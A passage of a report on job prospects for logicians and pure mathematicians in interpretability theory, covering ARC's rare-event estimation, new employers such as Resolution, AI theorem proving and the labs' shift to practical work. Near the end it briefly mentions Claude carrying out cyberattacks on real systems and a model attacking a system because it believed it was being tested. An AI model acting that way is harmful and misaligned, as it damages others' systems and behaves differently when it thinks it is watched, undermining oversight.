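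The calculation gets harder with more layers, because a neuron in the second layer receives a sum of ReLU outputs, which aren't normally distributed. But in a wide network with random weights, each sum has many terms of similar size, so it is nearly normal. ARC's algorithm starts from this approximation and tracks the main departures from it through the network. It describes these departures with cumulants, a series of numbers that begins with the mean and the variance. The later cumulants measure features such as lopsidedness and are zero for a normal distribution.

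*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares this method with sampling. For layers of n neurons and a typical error of ε, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², because each run multiplies vectors by n × n weight matrices and halving the error takes four times as many runs. ARC's best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², as long as the number of layers is fixed and ε is small enough relative to the width. In tests with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It often took longer than sampling to run, because ARC had not seriously tried to optimise it for the hardware.

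The advantage is larger for rare events. Running a network N times reveals almost nothing about an event with a probability far below 1/N. With a similar amount of computation, ARC's method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N to within 30%. A physicist's blog post, *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, explains why this would matter for safety. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, and an analysis of the network shows that each has a probability below 10⁻¹⁰. The probability of catastrophe is then below 10⁻³⁰, which nobody could establish by testing.

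So far the method works only for networks with random weights. Training can create specific, important departures from the normal distribution, and the algorithm would need information about which ones to track. ARC hopes to supply this as a kind of advice, updated at every training step. It compares the result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, and expects the inductive step to be much harder.

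The programme is based on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle, which holds that a "mechanistic" algorithm, one that exploits a network's structure, can estimate any quantity at least as well as random sampling. According to *Low probability estimation*, which summarises a talk on ARC's work, the principle might provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

ARC's programme seems separate from the three theories. Researchers in causal abstraction want to know which algorithm a network runs, and those who study features want to know what it represents. ARC wants an accurate estimate, even if the reasoning behind it doesn't make sense to a person. The Alignment Research Center's 2023 advert, *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, describes the goal as a formal kind of heuristic argument that a machine could check but that, unlike a proof, might turn out to be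 wrong.

### ARC's staff and what it asks for

In September 2026 the Alignment Research Center listed five full-time researchers on its team page. MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, a page for prospective research fellows, describes their backgrounds:

| Researcher | Training |
|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Doctorate in statistical learning theory |
| Jacob Hilton | Doctorate in set theory |
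| Victor Lecomte | Doctorate from Stanford, with research in computational complexity |
| Mike Winer | Statistical physics |
| Wilson Wu | Degree unknown; earlier work on compact proofs about networks |

Set theory is a branch of mathematical logic, so Hilton is a logician by training. Before joining ARC, he worked at OpenAI on training models with human feedback, how performance grows with scale, and interpretability. ARC's results on random networks use probability theory and no set theory, so he probably draws on general mathematical skill more than on his thesis work. George Robinson, who worked on the same results and apparently came from algebraic number theory, is no longer among the full-time researchers.

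ARC has grown slowly. In 2023, its theory team had three permanent members and up to three temporary ones. Its job advert that year offered most hires between $150,000 and $400,000, and compared the work to academic research in pure mathematics or theoretical computer science. Applicants took a three-hour test of mathematics and computer science puzzles.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now recruits mainly through visiting posts, which typically last ten weeks and are open all year. Most of the team joined this way, and ARC has much higher standards for people who apply directly for a permanent post. Most successful candidates have a strong theoretical background in a subject such as mathematics, physics or computer science. Experience with machine learning experiments helps but isn't essential. ARC's fellowships through MATS require only the mathematics a strong undergraduate would know,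 so applicants don't need a doctorate in logic.

A physicist who visited ARC for two weeks found that it ran much like an academic computer science group, with regular meetings, papers and talks. Much of the day went to arguing about combinatorics problems at a whiteboard. ARC chose problems that suited the visitor's background in statistical physics, and would presumably do the same for a mathematician.

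In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) expects ARC to grow rapidly and promises another hiring round for researchers, but he puts the chance of achieving its most ambitious goals at about 10%. He thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but less than 50% likely that such explanations are practical to find. If the programme is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months, so anyone who leaves an academic career for one of these posts is taking a considerable risk.

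Mathematicians can also try the Alignment Research Center's problems without a job there. The center has set up a public contest with AIcrowd, a company that runs such competitions, to improve its estimates for random networks.

### Other employers of theorists

The largest new source of posts is Resolution, a non-profit that Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, founded with colleagues in 2026. It launched as Sequent, but Irving renamed it two weeks later because a formal verification start-up was already using that name.

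Resolution plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. One of its founders, Daniel Murfet, gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus, which applies singular learning theory (a geometric theory of learning) to AI safety. Resolution's planned research areas include complexity theory, learning theory, game theory and estimation of the kind ARC does. Causal abstraction and computation in superposition are not on the list. The project closest to the geometry of features is on low-dimensional structure in models' behaviour.

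The money comes from one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving. It has granted Resolution $160 million, of which $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. Resolution's salaries are well above those of universities and most non-profits, though it doesn't try to match the shares that AI companies offer. Coefficient Giving also supports MATS. Under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy, it appears in the acknowledgements of 120 AI safety papers, while no other philanthropic funder appears in more than ten. A change in its priorities could therefore affect many posts.

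Resolution has advertised for philosophers too, so logicians with a doctorate in philosophy have another route into this work. The job listing, *Research Scientist (Philosophy)* on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, describes original research that connects conceptual questions to experiments. Resolution has also added a team for agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it means to be a rational agent. Its announcement, *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, warns that the work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligent AI arrives soon.

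Some smaller employers do work closer to the theories of features. Simplex studies the geometry of how a model represents what might come next in its input. For its *Research Scientist* post, it asks for people who can do rigorous mathematics and work directly with real models and data, and it offers between $140,000 and $200,000.

An advert on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board sought researchers to build mathematical models of how neural networks learn features from data. The models use percolation theory, the study of how clusters form in random networks. Applicants needed a doctorate or equivalent research experience in mathematics, physics, neuroscience, computer science or complexity science, and applications closed in June 2026. This is one of the few adverts for work on a theory of features that explicitly welcome mathematicians.

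Short-term positions are easier to find. PIBBSS, a research residency, describes a competitive applicant as someone with a doctorate or a postdoctoral post in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science. Interpretability is one of its many subjects, which range from voting theory to control.

### How many posts go to logicians and pure mathematicians?

No source counts these posts by the holder's doctorate, so any figure has to rest on assumptions. The range below covers posts in the three theories:

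| Assumption | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability researchers in 2026 | 150 | 300 |
| Share who work mainly on theory | 10% | 20% |
| Share of theorists with a doctorate in logic or pure mathematics | 10% | 30% |
| Resulting posts | 1.5 | 18 |

The low figure for researchers is the 122 from 2025 plus a year's growth. The high figure doubles it to allow for academics and for company teams missing from the count. The share of theorists is a guess, based on most interpretability research being experimental. The last share is also a guess, but one of ARC's five researchers and two of the six authors with a known field fall into this group. Both samples are tiny and neither is random.

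The estimate is therefore between two and about twenty posts worldwide. It could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but only much larger errors would bring it to several hundred. Even if a third of all interpretability researchers were theorists and half of those theorists had such a doctorate, the high figure would be only 50.

Including ARC and a fully staffed Resolution would raise the range to about 7 to 44 posts. ARC adds one or two, and Resolution would add between 4 and 24 if it reached its planned size and the same shares applied to its whole staff. Most of the additional posts don't exist yet, and few of the people in them would work on the three theories.

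### What employers look for

For an individual applicant, the number of people competing for posts matters more than the number of posts. Research fellowships in AI safety were expected to produce between 2,000 and 2,500 graduates in 2026, about three times the estimated size of the whole technical field. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 about what was holding organisations back. The most common problem in technical work was a shortage of senior people who could supervise newcomers. Even organisations with money couldn't take on many juniors, so they hired people who needed little supervision. Employers want people who can work independently in AI research, and even a mathematician with several years of independent research may need a mentor again after changing fields.

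Mathematicians from outside the field also lack references that employers trust. Employers told MATS that the best evidence about a candidate was having worked with that person, or a strong recommendation from someone they trusted in AI safety. They gave academic references little weight because professors praise nearly all their students. A fellowship or visiting post gives an employer time to watch someone work, which may explain why ARC relies on ten-week visits.

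Technical employers mostly wanted people who could run experiments quickly within an existing research programme. They also wanted people who could navigate a large codebase and judge which research directions were promising. A doctorate in pure mathematics may develop that kind of judgement, but it teaches neither coding nor experimental work. The AI companies also give their own engineers many of the jobs that involve turning research into products. ARC is therefore unusual in treating machine learning experience as optional.

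Most of the technical organisations expected people who create new research programmes to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the routine experiments. That could help theorists. MATS describes its findings as impressions from interviews, and it did not formally check how accurate the predictions in its 2024 report had been.

### When AI systems prove the theorems

The most prominent mathematician to move into AI safety is Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026. About a week later, BetaKit reported that he was leaving the University of Toronto for OpenAI (*U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*). He joined OpenAI's safety team, according to mathbabe's *AI Skeptics* (2026).

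Tsimerman is a number theorist, but logic is important to his work. Hygema, in *A Notre Dame Connection to a 2026 Fields Medal*, notes that the prize recognised his use of o-minimality, an idea from model theory. Model theory is the branch of logic that studies mathematical structures through the statements true in them. In an o-minimal structure, every definable set of numbers consists of finitely many points and intervals. This rules out sets such as the solutions of sin x = 0, which are infinitely many separate points, and lets mathematicians prove strong theorems about the shapes that remain.

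His move is good evidence that a leading AI company values mathematical talent, but much weaker evidence of demand for people with an ordinary doctorate, since very few mathematicians win a Fields Medal. He also didn't move to work on the three theories. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) reports that he wants mathematicians to study how systems of AI agents behave and to prove that such systems won't act in unintended ways.

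According to the same article, Tsimerman was rethinking his career because he expects AI to be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years. He has stopped taking graduate students because he worries about preparing them for a profession that may not exist. If he is right, someone who starts a doctorate in pure mathematics now could finish after skill at proving theorems has lost most of its market value.

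AI systems already prove research-level theorems. In May 2026, OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In October, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a refutation of two standard hypotheses about how quickly computers can solve certain problems, after simplifying and strengthening a proof produced by an internal Anthropic model. Both hypotheses resemble the orthogonal vectors conjecture, which Adler and Shavit used as evidence that some improvements to their networks were impossible. Conjectures of this kind, and the specialist training that taught people to trust them, have become less reliable guides to what is impossible.

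Irving and his co-founders think human researchers still have an advantage in deciding what to prove. They suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that AI models can't yet do this as well as the best people. The three theories fit this view, since the hard part was often asking the right question. Even Peng and colleagues, who used AI for their final proofs, had to decide what it means for a feature to be atomic.

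More work doesn't necessarily mean more jobs, because a few people with good judgement could direct many AI systems. Employers are already preparing for this. ARC's researchers use AI extensively, and Christiano is hiring someone to lead the automation of their work. Resolution expects to spend heavily on AI models and doesn't plan to recruit people who still need substantial mentoring. Its founders acknowledge that this may reduce opportunities for young researchers. The employers whom MATS interviewed also expected to need fewer junior technical staff within two to five years.

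Automation could also create work for theorists. Resolution's founders argue that theory makes automated research easier to trust, because a proof filters out bad ideas far better than an experiment does. If they are right, some of the money for automating AI safety research will pay for theorists who can set the problems. Nobody has yet shown that this works on a large scale, and the founders doubt that automation will succeed in time. For now, making proofs easier to produce probably helps established researchers with good problems more than it helps recent graduates whose main skill is solving them.

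### The AI companies turn to nearer-term work

Demand also depends on what kind of interpretability AI companies want. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up its ambition to reverse-engineer networks in favour of solving practical safety problems and measuring the results.

A year later, Anthropic's team described a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team used to concentrate on fully understanding networks by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. It now gives more weight to research that can help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so researchers have to look at activations to see what they are doing. The team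 also investigates incidents in which Claude has behaved badly, such as cyberattacks on real systems.

Theories that may take years to become useful fit poorly into this schedule. The team still does some basic science on how models reason and generalise, so the change doesn't rule out theorists, but they will have to compete with projects expected to produce results sooner.

Causal abstraction may have the best chance in that competition. An investigator who claims that a model attacked a system because the model believed it was being tested makes a causal claim about the model's internal states. The theory specifies what would count as evidence for that claim. It also gives a reason for caution, because a flexible enough search can find support for almost anything. But the investigator also has to run the interventions on a very large model, usually under time pressure. A company with one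 post to fill would probably choose an experimenter who understands the theory over a logician who can't yet run the experiment.
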